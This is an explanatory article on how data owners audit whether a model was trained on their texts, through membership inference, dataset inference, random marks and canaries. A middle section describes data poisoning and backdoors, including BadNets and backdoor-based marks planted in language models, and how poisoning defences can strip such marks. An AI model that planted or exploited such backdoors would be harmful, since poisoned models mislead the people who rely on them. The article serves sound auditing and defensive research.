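# How data owners test whether a model was trained on their data, and what defences against data poisoning do to those tests

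## The parties, the two kinds of test, and the link with poisoning

In a training-data audit, the owner of some data looks for traces of it in a machine-learning model that someone else trained. Developers rarely disclose their training data in full, and disputes over its use have reached the courts. *Position* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) cites Getty Images' suit against the image-model company Stability AI and the New York Times' suit against OpenAI, both of which allege training without permission. An owner can test for the data as published, or can mark it before publication and later look for the mark in the model. Marking is technically similar to data poisoning, an attack in which someone tampers with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Developers' defences against poisoning may also destroy an owner's mark.

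### Contributor, curator, trainer

Suppose a news archive has 40,000 articles on the open web, and its staff suspect that a company trained a language model on them. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token of a text, where a token is a whole word or a fragment of one. *Mendata* (Huang, Gong and Reiter, 2023), a paper on cleaning tampered training data, distinguishes three roles. A data contributor holds data and publishes it, a data curator collects data from many sources and prepares and labels it, and a model trainer trains a model on what the curator supplies. One company can be both curator and trainer. The archive counts as a contributor even if it never dealt with the company or agreed to contribute anything.

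News publishers are already in dispute with one curator, Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies web pages into an online repository that AI companies use for training. In April 2026 a group of 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, opted out of it, according to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026). The demands of the publishers' trade body, the News/Media Alliance, include removal of articles on request and terms of use that forbid AI purposes, according to its *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*. The New York Times and a group of regional newspapers have made a similar complaint about a commercial intermediary, Brave Software, which makes a web browser. They accuse it of selling scraped news to AI developers as training data, as Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped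 Content* reports.

Even if the archive gets its pages removed from a repository, it cannot tell whether trainers have already used them. Trainers may still hold copies they downloaded earlier, and the curator may have dropped or altered some articles before any trainer received them. The archive can see neither step, so it has to look for evidence in the finished model.

### Testing data as it stands, or marking it first

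A passive test leaves the data alone. It relies on a regularity: training on a text tends to raise the probability that the model assigns to that text. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, give the usual measure, the average log-likelihood:

LL(x) = (1/L) · Σ log f(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here L is the number of tokens in the text x, and f is the probability that the model gives each token, given the tokens before it. If the tokens in a three-token passage get probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the passage has a probability of 0.01 and an average log-likelihood of about −1.54 (in natural logarithms). Researchers often flip the sign and call the result the loss, here 1.54, so a low loss means that the model predicted the text well.

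Membership inference decides in this way whether one given article was in the training set. Dataset inference pools the weak signals from many articles, perhaps all 40,000, into one decision about the collection. Both tests face the problem that a match report full of stock phrases gets a low loss whether or not the model was trained on it. The archive therefore needs a baseline for its articles, usually held-out data, meaning comparable text that it knows the trainer did not have.

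In data tracing, the owner marks the data by changing it before release. Zhang and colleagues imagine a news provider that adds a random nine-digit identifier to every article it posts. *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2026) instead describes an owner who rewords whole documents with a language model whose word choices follow a secret key, then looks for the statistical imprint of that key in the suspect model. An owner who has marked the data knows in advance what to look for and how to probe for it, but the marking has to happen before the data is copied. If a crawler copied the archive's back catalogue in 2023, the archive can mark only new articles and fresh versions of old ones, and must rely on passive tests for the copies already taken.

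*SoK* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 27 papers, calls the two approaches non-intrusive and intrusive auditing, while *VICTOR* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a method for video datasets, calls them passive and proactive auditing. Almost every method in the survey needs either a change to the data or an additional dataset for comparison, so an owner who has prepared neither has few options.

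### What a test has to show

The archive has to show that the model's behaviour would be unlikely if the trainer had not used its articles. A low loss on them is not enough by itself. The null hypothesis is the assumption that a test tries to overturn, which here is roughly "the trainer did not use these articles". Zhang and colleagues find that wording too loose, because it covers every possible training set without the articles, including sets full of near-copies. They instead imagine that the trainer collects a dataset containing the articles, then flips a coin to decide whether to remove them. The null hypothesis, H₀, is that the model was trained on the dataset with the articles removed, and the alternative, H₁, is that it was trained on the full dataset.

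The owner then computes some number T from the model f and the data x, for instance the loss, and decides beforehand on a set S of values that will count as a positive result. Two probabilities describe how good the test is:

- false positive rate = Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S | H₀]
- true positive rate = Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S | H₁]

Suppose a laboratory trains 100 models with the archive's articles and 100 without. The test comes out positive for 40 of the first group and 5 of the second, so the true positive rate is 40% and the false positive rate is 5%. A stricter threshold lowers both rates. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, and the area under the curve (AUC) summarises it as a single number.

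The AUC is also the probability that the test gives a higher score to a model trained on the data than to one that was not, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. One of Kirchenbauer and colleagues' experiments had two models of each kind, which makes four pairs, so its AUC of 0.75 amounts to ordering three pairs correctly. With so few models, reversing one pair changes the AUC by 0.25. Their largest comparisons had 96 positive and 96 negative trials, or 9,216 pairs.

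Researchers like the AUC partly because it spares them from choosing a threshold, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out. An owner who wants to accuse a company has to choose one. For that purpose the true positive rate at a fixed, low false positive rate is more informative. Niu and colleagues report an average of 42% at a false positive rate of 5% for three commercial models, GPT-5-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-4.5-Haiku. Their percentages count short texts: 42 in 100 texts from the training data gave a positive result, against 5 in 100 others. (Their benchmark separates the two groups of texts by date, which Zhang and colleagues regard as a serious flaw, since newer text differs from older text for reasons that have nothing to do with training.)

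Even a false positive rate of 5% can produce more wrong accusations than correct ones. If 10 of 1,000 models on the market had used the archive's articles, a test with that rate and a true positive rate of 40% would lead to 4 correct accusations and about 50 wrong ones.

The p-value of a result is the probability of getting one at least as extreme if the trainer did not use the data. Suppose the archive draws one code at random from 100 possible codes and prints it under its articles. Later it ranks all 100 codes by the probability that the model assigns to them, and its own code comes third. If the trainer never used the articles, that code was equally likely to land on any rank, so it would come third or better 3 times in 100, and p = 0.03. With nine digits there are a billion possible codes, and if the archive counts only a place in the top 1,000 as positive, the false positive rate is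 at most one in a million. Neither figure is the probability that the trainer is innocent, which also depends on how plausible the suspicion was before the test. The calculation works only because the archive drew the code at random; for unmarked articles, it is much harder to put an upper limit on the risk of a false accusation.

### How much of the model the owner can see

The tests a data owner can run depend on its access to the model. At the lowest level, the archive can only type a prompt and read the text that comes back. At the next level, the service also discloses token probabilities, from which the archive can compute the loss directly. At the highest level, the archive has the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and can compute anything from them, including a bias that a mark has left in them. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but most commercial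 models run behind interfaces that the model owners control.

Niu and colleagues use "black-box" for access to a model's answers only, and "gray-box" for access to token probabilities but not the weights. Zhang and colleagues use "black-box" more loosely: they describe membership inference attacks as typically black-box, but say in the same sentence that the attacks depend on the model's loss, which is unavailable to someone who sees only text. It is therefore worth checking whether a method described as black-box needs more than the model's answers.

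Many of the better-known passive tests need token probabilities, which have become scarce. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) write in *Uncovering the Tells* that the interfaces to leading models expose little or no such information. A user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* says that GPT-5 series models return the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" (logprobs are the logarithms of the token probabilities). An owner can partly make up for this by querying the model repeatedly. Niu and colleagues give the model the beginning of a text, sample the next word many times, and estimate the probability of the true next word from how often it, or a word of similar meaning, comes up. At 100 samples per word, a 500-word article would take 50,000 queries. On commercial models, they cut the number of samples to ten per word to control the cost.

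Marking the data does not by itself remove the problem, because the detector of Kirchenbauer and colleagues needs the model's next-token prediction at each position of the marked text, which they concede is costly to get through a commercial interface. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, 2026) instead uses a mark that makes randomly chosen pairs of words occur together more often, which an owner can detect from the model's generated text alone.

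### Poisoning, and marking as its harmless relative

Data poisoning attacks differ in what the attacker wants. Untargeted poisoning, which the US standards institute NIST (2025) calls availability poisoning, degrades the model's overall performance. In an early example, researchers trained a spam filter on spam that contained many words from legitimate mail, which made the filter reject more legitimate mail. Targeted poisoning changes the model's output for one or a few inputs, or, in one variant, for a whole subpopulation of inputs. A backdoor is a learned response that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. In BadNets, an attack from 2017, the attackers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to the class the attackers had chosen. Targeted attacks and backdoors are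 harder to notice than untargeted attacks because they leave ordinary accuracy intact.

Poisoning attacks also differ in whether they alter the labels. BadNets is a dirty-label attack, which altered the labels as well as the images. A clean-label attack alters only the inputs. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where an attacker can submit files to a shared platform but antivirus software labels them. Clean-label backdoors usually need more poisoned examples, but they suit an outside contributor better because the curator often assigns the labels. The distinction matters less for a language model learning to predict the next token, because the labels come from the text itself and whoever writes the text controls both inputs and labels.

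Huang, Gong and Reiter classify poisoning and tracing as training-data manipulation. In both, a contributor changes data so that a model trained on it acquires a hidden property that the contributor wants. A poisoner wants the model to misclassify a certain input, or every input with the trigger, while the archive wants the model to have a detectable bias that reveals that its articles were used.

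Several tracing methods are themselves poisoning methods. *Targeted Data Poisoning for Black-Box Audio Datasets Ownership Verification* (2025) describes how a dataset's provider can use targeted poisoning to teach a model a harmless behaviour on secret inputs called keys, and reports detection with high confidence when only 1% of the data is altered. *Winter Soldier* (2025) uses poisoned samples to teach a language model a behaviour that appears nowhere in the training text, which the owner can check for using the model's few top-ranked next tokens. Du and colleagues also list image-marking schemes built directly on BadNets.

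Yuan and colleagues warn that an attacker can exploit a backdoor that an owner planted as a mark, even if the owner meant no harm, so their own method keeps the true labels. A trainer who removes a backdoor mark may only be fixing a security flaw.

More often, the trainer or curator will not know what the hidden property is for, or even that it exists. Huang, Gong and Reiter design for this case. Their "generality goal" requires a defence to work without knowledge of the manipulation method or of the property the contributor wanted. Their own defence uses purification, which alters suspect data instead of discarding it, and in their experiments on images it worked against both poisoning and tracing. A defence of this kind can remove the archive's mark even when nobody intends to frustrate an audit.

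Hiding the mark well only partly solves the problem. Kirchenbauer and colleagues observe that a trainer who cannot tell marked articles from unmarked ones cannot efficiently filter out the marked ones. But a curator who alters everything outside a trusted reference set does not need to tell them apart. The archive could announce which articles carry marks and explain that the marks are benign, but this would also tell every curator which articles to drop.

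Some defences against poisoning also weaken passive tests, which don't rely on a planted mark. Differential privacy, which NIST lists among the defences against targeted poisoning, is a training guarantee that limits how much any one example can change the model's behaviour. The same limit applies to a poisoned example, a marked article and an unmarked article. The guarantee weakens as the number of examples from the same owner grows, so it protects a trainer less against a claim about 40,000 articles than against a claim about one.

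## Testing unmarked data with membership and dataset inference

Passive tests do little better than guessing at whether a large language model was trained on a particular article. Pooling a thousand articles can produce a convincing p-value, but so can a slight difference in style between the archive's articles and the texts it compares them with, even if the model wasn't trained on those articles.

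### Query, score, threshold

To test one article, the archive runs it through the model, computes a single score from the token probabilities and compares the score with a threshold. In the simplest version, from Yeom and colleagues in 2018, the score is the loss, and an article counts as a member (a text in the training set) if its loss is below the threshold. The archive can set the threshold using texts that the trainer cannot have had. With 100 such texts and an accepted false positive rate of 5%, it puts the threshold between the fifth- and sixth-lowest of their losses.

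Later scores are meant to correct for texts that are easy to predict even for a model that wasn't trained on them. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) compares the five scores below. L(x; M) is the loss of the suspect model M on the text x, and a lower score suggests that M was trained on x.

| Score | Formula | Correction for easy texts |
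|---|---|---|
| Loss | L(x; M) | none |
| Reference model | L(x; M) − L(x; M_ref) | subtracts another model's loss on the same text |
| Zlib | L(x; M) / zlib(x) | divides by the text's size after compression with the program zlib |
| Neighbourhood | L(x; M) − average L(x̃; M) | subtracts the same model's loss on slightly altered copies x̃ |
| Min-K% | average of −log p over the K% least likely tokens | leaves out the predictable tokens |

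In a ten-token sentence from a match report, eight tokens might have a probability of 0.9 whether or not the model trained on the report. The other two, a surname and an attendance figure, might each have a probability of 0.01 without training and 0.05 with it. Training on the report would then lower the average loss per token from 1.01 to 0.68. Min-K% with K = 20 averages the loss over only the two least likely tokens, so it would fall from 4.61 to 3.00.

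A tester with a lot of computing power can train models for comparison. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained "shadow models" to imitate the target. They used their own data, so they knew which records each shadow model had trained on. They then trained a second classifier to distinguish a shadow model's outputs on those records from its outputs on others, and applied it to the target's outputs. Its median accuracy was 94% against classifiers that Google's commercial service had built from 10,000 shopping records, and 74% against those built by Amazon's.

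The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues published in 2022, calibrates the test separately for each text. The tester trains many reference models on random halves of a pool of data, so about half of the models are trained on the article. Suppose the loss on the article averages 1.9 in the models trained on it and 2.0 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If the suspect model's loss is 1.85, the score is about 2.7, because that loss is about 2.7 times as likely under the first distribution as under the second. A later method, RMIA, also compares the article with other texts from the same population, and can work with one or two reference models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried both and found LiRA more effective on language models.

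### Why single documents are hard to detect

Many early successes were against models that had trained on the same data at least ten times. Large language models usually get about one pass over billions or trillions of tokens. Duan and colleagues tried their five scores on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and were trained on a public dataset called the Pile. On the largest model and the Pile as a whole, the loss had an AUC of 0.513, and the best score, which uses a reference model, had an AUC of 0.558. No score reached 0.6 on any type of text except code from GitHub.

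One explanation is that later training weakens the effect of any one text. In *Perturb Your Data*, Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026) continued training a small Pythia model on sets of 500 texts mixed into a larger stream. When the stream was 500 million tokens long, four scores had AUCs between 0.63 and 0.85. At 5 billion tokens, their AUCs were between 0.50 and 0.56. Duan and colleagues found that repetition has the opposite effect, with AUC rising roughly in line with the number of passes over the data.

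They also give overlap between texts as an explanation. In the average Wikipedia article that Pythia's trainers had held out, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences also appeared in the training set. The archive would have the same problem with a news agency report that fifty other papers printed, since the model may have been trained on another paper's copy and not on the archive's page. Overlap can't be the whole explanation, though, because code had both the most overlap (76.9%) and the highest AUC.

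Small edits can also defeat a test. Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in training texts with similar ones and used thresholds at which the tests wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary texts the model had not trained on. The tests flagged only 2.3% to 8.2% of the edited training texts, a lower rate than for the unseen texts. This may be partly because the substituted words read less naturally. Still, an archive should test the exact version that a crawler would have found.

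The poor results may have come from using scores that take little compute. Hayes and colleagues checked this by training more than 4,000 GPT-2-type models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and running LiRA with 128 reference models for each target. After one pass over a training set of the usual size for the model, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and the largest model had an AUC of 0.553. When they trained a model with 140 million parameters for ten passes over its data, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last.

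The verdict on many individual texts could also change with the random seed that set the order of the training data. Of the 1,000 texts that scored highest against one model, 287 were not in its training set. Hayes and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on how well weaker attacks would do in this setting. An outside data owner would struggle to match these results, because LiRA requires training models in the same way as the target, on similar data. The largest model in the study was also far smaller than current commercial models.

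Newer scores do not perform much better than older ones. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 attacks on the OLMo 2 models, whose developers publish all their training data. The best average AUC was 0.68, and one of the two methods that reached it was the old zlib score. Its average was 0.78 on data from a middle stage of training, which included easily detectable maths problems, but 0.59 on the pre-training data, where most web text ends up. AUCs rose as models grew to 13 billion parameters and were about level from there to 32 billion. Ordinary news text may be harder still to detect, because Shi and colleagues excluded unseen texts that overlapped heavily with the training set, and Duan and colleagues found that this kind of filter raises the AUC.

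### Pooling weak signals

A signal that is useless for one article can be strong over a thousand. Suppose training shifts the average score by 0.1 standard deviations. If the scores follow a normal distribution, that corresponds to an AUC of about 0.53, within the range that Duan and colleagues measured. To compare n suspect articles with m held-out ones, the archive divides the difference in means, d (in standard deviations), by the amount it would vary by chance:

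z = d / √(1/n + 1/m)

With 10 articles in each set, z = 0.1/√0.2 ≈ 0.22, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 41% of the time. With 1,000 in each set, z = 0.1/√0.002 ≈ 2.2 and p ≈ 0.013. The size of the smaller set limits how strong the evidence can be. If the archive tests all 40,000 articles but has only 200 held-out texts, z is 1.4 and p is about 0.08.

Maini and two colleagues introduced dataset inference in 2021, for classifiers. It relied on the tendency of training examples to lie further than new examples from the boundary between two classes. In a simplified mathematical model, they also showed that membership inference on one example approaches a coin flip as the training set grows. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, adapted the method to language models:

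1. The owner supplies a suspect set and a held-out set from the same source, and the tester splits each into parts A and B.
2. The tester computes 52 membership scores for every text in the A parts. Many of these are variants of one another.
3. A linear regression on the A parts finds the weighted combination of scores that best separates suspect texts from held-out ones.
4. The tester applies those weights to the B parts and uses a t-test, a standard comparison of two means, to check whether the suspect texts look more like training data than the held-out ones.

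The method combines scores with a regression because no single score works on every kind of text. It splits the data because a regression on 52 scores can find some combination that separates the texts it was fitted to.

Maini and colleagues tried this on all 20 parts of the Pile, with 1,000 texts from each. The p-value was below 0.1 for every part, and often below 10⁻³⁰. For more than half of the parts, about 100 texts were enough. When they compared two halves of the held-out data, which the model had not trained on, no p-value fell below 0.1. A cut-off of 0.1 is lenient for an accusation because it allows a false positive rate of one in ten, but many of the results would have passed a far stricter one.

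Their method needs access to the model's loss, which they expect a court or another trusted arbiter to obtain. It also needs a held-out set that comes from the same distribution as the suspect set and that the owner has never shared. They suggest that a writer could use unpublished drafts.

### When the two sets differ in style

The formula for z uses the difference between the two means, whatever caused it. Suppose the trainer never used the archive's articles. The archive compares 1,000 of them with 1,000 unpublished drafts, and because editors have polished the published versions, the mean scores differ by 0.1 standard deviations. Then z is again 2.2 and p again 0.013. With 40,000 texts in each set, z would be 14. More documents reduce the chance variation but leave the difference in style intact, so the false accusation looks stronger. A difference in the opposite direction could hide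 real training. Fitting a regression makes the problem worse, because it gives weight to any score that separates the two sets, including one that picks up only style.

Differences between the members and non-members, known as distribution shift, had inflated many of the published results. The members in WikiMIA, a popular benchmark, came from older Wikipedia pages, and the non-members came from pages written in 2023 or later. When Maini and colleagues replaced the members with older Wikipedia text that the Pythia models had not trained on either, Min-K% still separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.7. In a similar experiment, Duan and colleagues kept the members and swapped the non-members for later Wikipedia articles, which raised the AUC of the reference-model score from 0.579 to 0.796.

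In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tried to separate members from non-members in eight published test datasets without using the suspect model. They looked only at the texts (or, for images, the captions) and beat the best reported attack on every dataset. On WikiMIA, at a false positive rate of 5%, a classifier that counted words identified 94.7% of the members, while the best attack identified 43.2%. Just checking whether a text mentioned any date from 2023 or later identified 52.3%.

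Careful matching did not always help. One dataset paired scientific papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023, but checking for a few telltale words still worked slightly better than the best attack (a true positive rate of 2.7% against 2.5%, at a false positive rate of 1%). Papers from March were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a label for submissions to a computer vision conference. The attacks may still detect training data, but these benchmarks could not show whether they do.

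An owner can use the blind test to check the baseline. If a classifier can tell the archive's suspect articles from its held-out ones without access to the model, the archive has no sound baseline. Shi and colleagues ran this check on their own benchmark after matching the two groups for vocabulary and, where they could, for date and quality. The classifier's AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. When they built a second version with mismatched groups, the AUC of some attacks changed by as much as 0.42, and none of the 15 attacks that work without labelled examples was robust to the mismatch. Passing the blind test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a better classifier might find a difference that word counts miss.

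### Doing without real held-out data

Many owners have no matched held-out set. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) points out that the source of a dataset may no longer be available, so no more data can be sampled from it. For example, a newspaper may have closed, or an author may have died without leaving drafts.

One response is to generate the missing held-out texts. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) describes post-hoc dataset inference, in which the tester fine-tunes a small language model on half of the owner's documents, then has it write new endings for passages from the other half. The real endings are used as the suspect set and the generated endings as the held-out set. Because machine-written endings differ in style from real ones, the tester trains two classifiers to tell them apart. One uses only the text, and the other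 also uses membership scores from the suspect model. The tester counts the result as evidence of training only if the classifier with the scores performs better.

In principle, this subtracts the difference in style. Zarzecki and colleagues tested it with 2,000 documents from each of four parts of the Pile, on four sizes of Pythia model. They also tested the original dataset inference, with real held-out text, and a third method, CoDeC. CoDeC places another text from the same dataset in front of each text and measures how often this lowers the model's confidence, because an extra example should help less if the model was already trained on the dataset.

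| Method | Training detected (of 16 cases) | False positives (of 16 cases without training) |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference, real held-out text | 12 | 0 |
| Post-hoc dataset inference, generated text | 0 | 4 |
| CoDeC | 16 | 16 |

Zarzecki and colleagues attribute the post-hoc method's failure to its generator, which could not learn to write realistic endings from only 2,000 documents. The method might work better for an archive with 40,000 articles. CoDeC's results varied with the kind of text and did not show which portion the trainer had used. Across all the team's experiments, including those on medical and Polish-language models, the three methods were right in 201 of 335 cases. Dataset inference with real held-out text also produced false positives when that text came from a different distribution.

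A yes or no may not be what the owner needs, since damages or a fair-use defence can depend on how much of a collection the trainer took. An earlier method, DUCI, estimates the share, but requires shadow models and known held-out data. Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, do without both, for image generators. They make non-members by having a different type of generator redraw each of the owner's images. They also pass the originals through that generator's encoder and decoder, so that both sets carry similar digital artefacts. Then they treat the membership scores of the owner's images as a mixture:

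p_U(s) = π · p_M(s) + (1 − π) · p_N(s)

Here p_U, p_M and p_N are the distributions of the score s among the owner's images, the members and the non-members, and π is the share of the owner's images that the trainer used. The owner knows p_U and p_N but not p_M. Suppose 30% of the redrawn images, which are non-members, have scores in a certain range, but 12% of the owner's images do. Non-members then make up at most 12/30, or 40%, of the owner's images, so the trainer must have used at least 60% of them.

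On a set of 1,000 images, the calculation took about 43 minutes on one graphics processor, while training a single shadow model for the same target would have taken more than 1,500 hours. The average error was 0.06 in the best case but above 0.2 on the one diffusion model tested (diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step). Łapacz and colleagues left out the case in which the trainer used none of the images, which they think ordinary dataset inference should handle. With errors of this size, an estimate that the trainer used 10% of the images does not establish that it used any.

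### The O'Reilly books

Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, applied a membership test to commercial models whose training data is secret. They used 34 books from the technical publisher O'Reilly Media, which offers parts of each book as a free preview and keeps the rest behind a paywall. OpenAI had no licence for the books.

DE-COP is a multiple-choice quiz. The model receives a paragraph of about 120 words along with three paraphrases written by another language model, and has to pick the original. The test repeats each question with the four options in all 24 possible orders, to cancel out any preference for a particular letter, and averages the results for each book. The quiz can work from answers alone, so an owner could run it on a service that hides token probabilities.

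A capable model can often pick out the human original without having trained on it. GPT-4o did so 78% of the time for books published after its training data ended, compared with 25% for guessing. Rosenblat and colleagues therefore compared results on older books, which OpenAI could have used, with results on newer ones. On paywalled text, GPT-4o did better on the older book in about 78 of the 95 possible pairs of one older and one newer book, an AUC of 0.82. GPT-4o Mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo had AUCs of 0.56 and 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

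The 95 pairs come from 19 older books and only five newer ones, and the 95% confidence interval for the AUC runs from 0.60 to 0.96. An early-release programme had put parts of two newer books online before the cutoff. If OpenAI trained on those two, the reported AUC is probably too low, but only three newer books remain as a clean baseline. When Rosenblat and colleagues shuffled the labels "older" and "newer" at random, 1.4% of the shuffles matched or beat the real result. But they ran the same check on nine combinations of model and text, and 1.4% was the lowest figure. A strict correction for nine attempts would raise it to about 13%, though that is too harsh for tests that share so much data.

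Splitting the books by date is open to an objection that Das and colleagues raised against other benchmarks, and they expected a book dataset from DE-COP's inventors to have the same flaw. Rosenblat and colleagues reply that the quiz compares each paragraph only with paraphrases of itself, so new topics and names should matter less. They also tried false cutoff dates. Dates earlier than the true one gave AUCs of 0.53 to 0.58 for single paragraphs, against 0.635 for the true date, as expected if training caused the difference. Some later dates gave higher AUCs than the true date, which Rosenblat and colleagues attribute to the two early-release books.

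The study is weaker evidence that OpenAI got past the paywall. GPT-4o's AUC was lower on the free previews, at 0.64, but the gap was no longer significant when Rosenblat and colleagues compared passages from just before and just after each preview's cutoff. Even if GPT-4o was trained on paywalled text, that text could have come from LibGen, a pirate library that held every book they tested, or from quotations elsewhere on the web. Tim O'Reilly, a co-author, runs the publisher, and its foundation paid for part of the work.

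The quiz may also stop working as models improve. On books they could not have trained on, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 31% of questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 78%. Rosenblat and colleagues estimate that once a model scores above 96% on such books, there may be no detectable difference between paragraphs it has trained on and those it has not.

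## Why membership scores fall short of proof, and what random choice adds

Suppose the archive has a good passive test and well-matched held-out texts, and a company's model gets a suspicious score on the archive's articles. Zhang and colleagues argue that this still doesn't prove the company used them, and that a better test wouldn't either. A convincing accusation needs an upper limit on the false positive rate, and they think nobody outside the company can establish one for unmarked data. An owner who made a random choice before publishing can establish one, because the chance of a false positive can then be calculated from how that choice was made.

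### Why outsiders cannot measure the false positive rate

The rate is for one text across many possible models. To measure it, the archive would have to repeat the company's training many times without its own articles. It can't do this even once, because it doesn't know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and a run would cost too much.

Owners therefore keep the one model they can query and run the test on many other unseen texts. The false positive rate they estimate this way can be far from the true rate. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model trained without article x has a loss on x of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, by chance. Its loss on every other unseen article is 1. The archive counts a loss below 0.5 as a sign of training. Half of the companies that trained without x would then test positive for it, so the true false positive rate is 50%. But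 an archive that ran the test on 10,000 other unseen articles would get no positives and estimate the rate at zero.

The numbers are invented, but real models have a milder form of the problem. Hayes and colleagues found that reordering the training data alone could change the verdict on many texts.

### Later texts, matched texts and drafts

The blind tests of Das and colleagues exposed the mismatch between older texts and the usual comparison set, which consists of texts written after the model's training data ends. Newer methods still need a comparison set. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026), for instance, computes its p-values by comparing the suspect record with reference records that the trainer did not use. A mismatch between these records that the owner can't detect would make the p-values misleading.

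Some researchers try to remove the mismatch by comparing texts from just before the cutoff date with texts from just after it. This tests only the archive's last few weeks of articles before the cutoff, and the company may not have trained on those. A cutoff of April 2023 is the date of the newest material in the whole training set. If the company last crawled the archive in 2022, the test will correctly find no trace of the spring 2023 articles but miss thousands of older ones that the company did use. Recent articles have also had less time to be copied across the web, so the model is less likely to have memorised them. The texts treated as unseen may also have been in the training data, since OpenAI, among others, acknowledges that its training data can include material from after the official cutoff.

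Maini and colleagues suggested using unpublished drafts, which avoids the dependence on dates. Drafts are often less polished than the published text, but Zhang and colleagues consider it more serious that publishing a text changes what other people write, and that the model may learn from their writing.

They imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list on which "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". The Leo Osborne version would then be an ideal held-out draft, identical in quality and style. Even if a company removes every excerpt of the books from its training data, its model will still assign a lower loss to the Harry Potter version, because the web is full of encyclopedia entries, reviews and fan fiction about Harry Potter and has none about Leo Osborne. A fair comparison would require rewriting the web as if she had picked the other name, then training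 a second model on it.

The archive would have this problem with an investigation that other newspapers quoted and followed up. The problem would be much smaller for a routine match report that nobody mentioned again, but the archive would need to show that nobody had mentioned it.

### Drawing at random before publication

The repair is to make the choice between versions truly random, and to make it about something that nobody will write about. The owner draws x at random from a set X of equally likely alternatives, publishes it, and later ranks all the alternatives by the model's loss. The test is positive if x is among the k lowest. Then, with |X| for the number of alternatives:

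false positive rate ≤ k / |X|

The proof takes two lines:

1. Fix any model whose training did not depend on the draw. At most k alternatives can hold the top k ranks, so a random x is one of them with probability at most k/|X|.
2. This is true of every such model, so it remains true on average over all the models that training could have produced.

The archive therefore doesn't need to know how the company trains or what else is in its data. The bound also covers the lucky model in the earlier example. If the odd article is one of 100 alternatives and only first place counts, a false accusation happens only if the owner draws that article and the training run comes out badly. The chance of both is 1/100 × 1/2, or 0.5%, which is within the 1% bound.

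For the nine-digit identifier described earlier, if only the top 1,000 ranks count as positive, the formula gives 1,000/1,000,000,000, or one in a million. Querying a model about all billion codes is impractical, but the archive can compare the real code with a random sample of decoys. If the real code ranks above all 9,999 decoys in a sample, p is 1 in 10,000. Getting p down to one in a million takes about a million queries.

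Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding such a string, called a canary, in the code of a web page, where crawlers will collect it but readers won't see or quote it. (Several marking schemes for text build on the same idea.) The guarantee can still fail in three ways:

- **The choice was not random.** If an editor picks 123-456-789, or the first digits are the date, almost any model will find the code easy to predict.
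- **The code leaked.** If a partner site reprints the article with its identifier, a model trained only on the reprint will also rank the code highly. The result then shows that a copy of the article was in the training data, but not that the company took it from the archive.
- **The owner made many attempts and reported one.** An archive that tests 50 innocent models at a false positive rate of 1% has about a 39% chance of at least one hit. Dividing the threshold by the number of attempts fixes this, provided the archive discloses them all.

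### Publishing one of two versions

A long code offers many alternatives for one item. Huang, Gong and Reiter (2024), in *A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models*, use only two alternatives per item, but many items:

1. The owner makes two marked versions of each item, both close to the original but as different from each other as possible. For a photograph, the owner adds a faint pattern to one copy and subtracts it from the other. For a sentence, a language model writes two paraphrases.
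2. The owner flips a coin for each item, publishes the version it selects and keeps the other secret.
3. Once the suspect model is available, the owner computes a membership score for both versions of each item.
4. The owner counts the pairs in which the published version has the higher score.

If the trainer did not use the data, each comparison is a fair coin flip, however poor the membership score is. A weak score makes the test miss real use, but it can't raise the false positive rate. If the published version wins in 550 of 1,000 pairs, the one-sided p-value is about 0.0009.

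Random choice makes the weak signals from passive tests usable as evidence. Suppose training on the archive's articles makes the published version beat the held-back version in only 51% of pairs. Over 1,000 pairs, that is indistinguishable from luck. Over 40,000 pairs, the archive would expect 20,400 wins against 20,000 by chance, a gap of four standard deviations, and p would be about 0.00003. Because a coin decided which version to hold back, adding more pairs does not magnify a difference in style, as it does with drafts.

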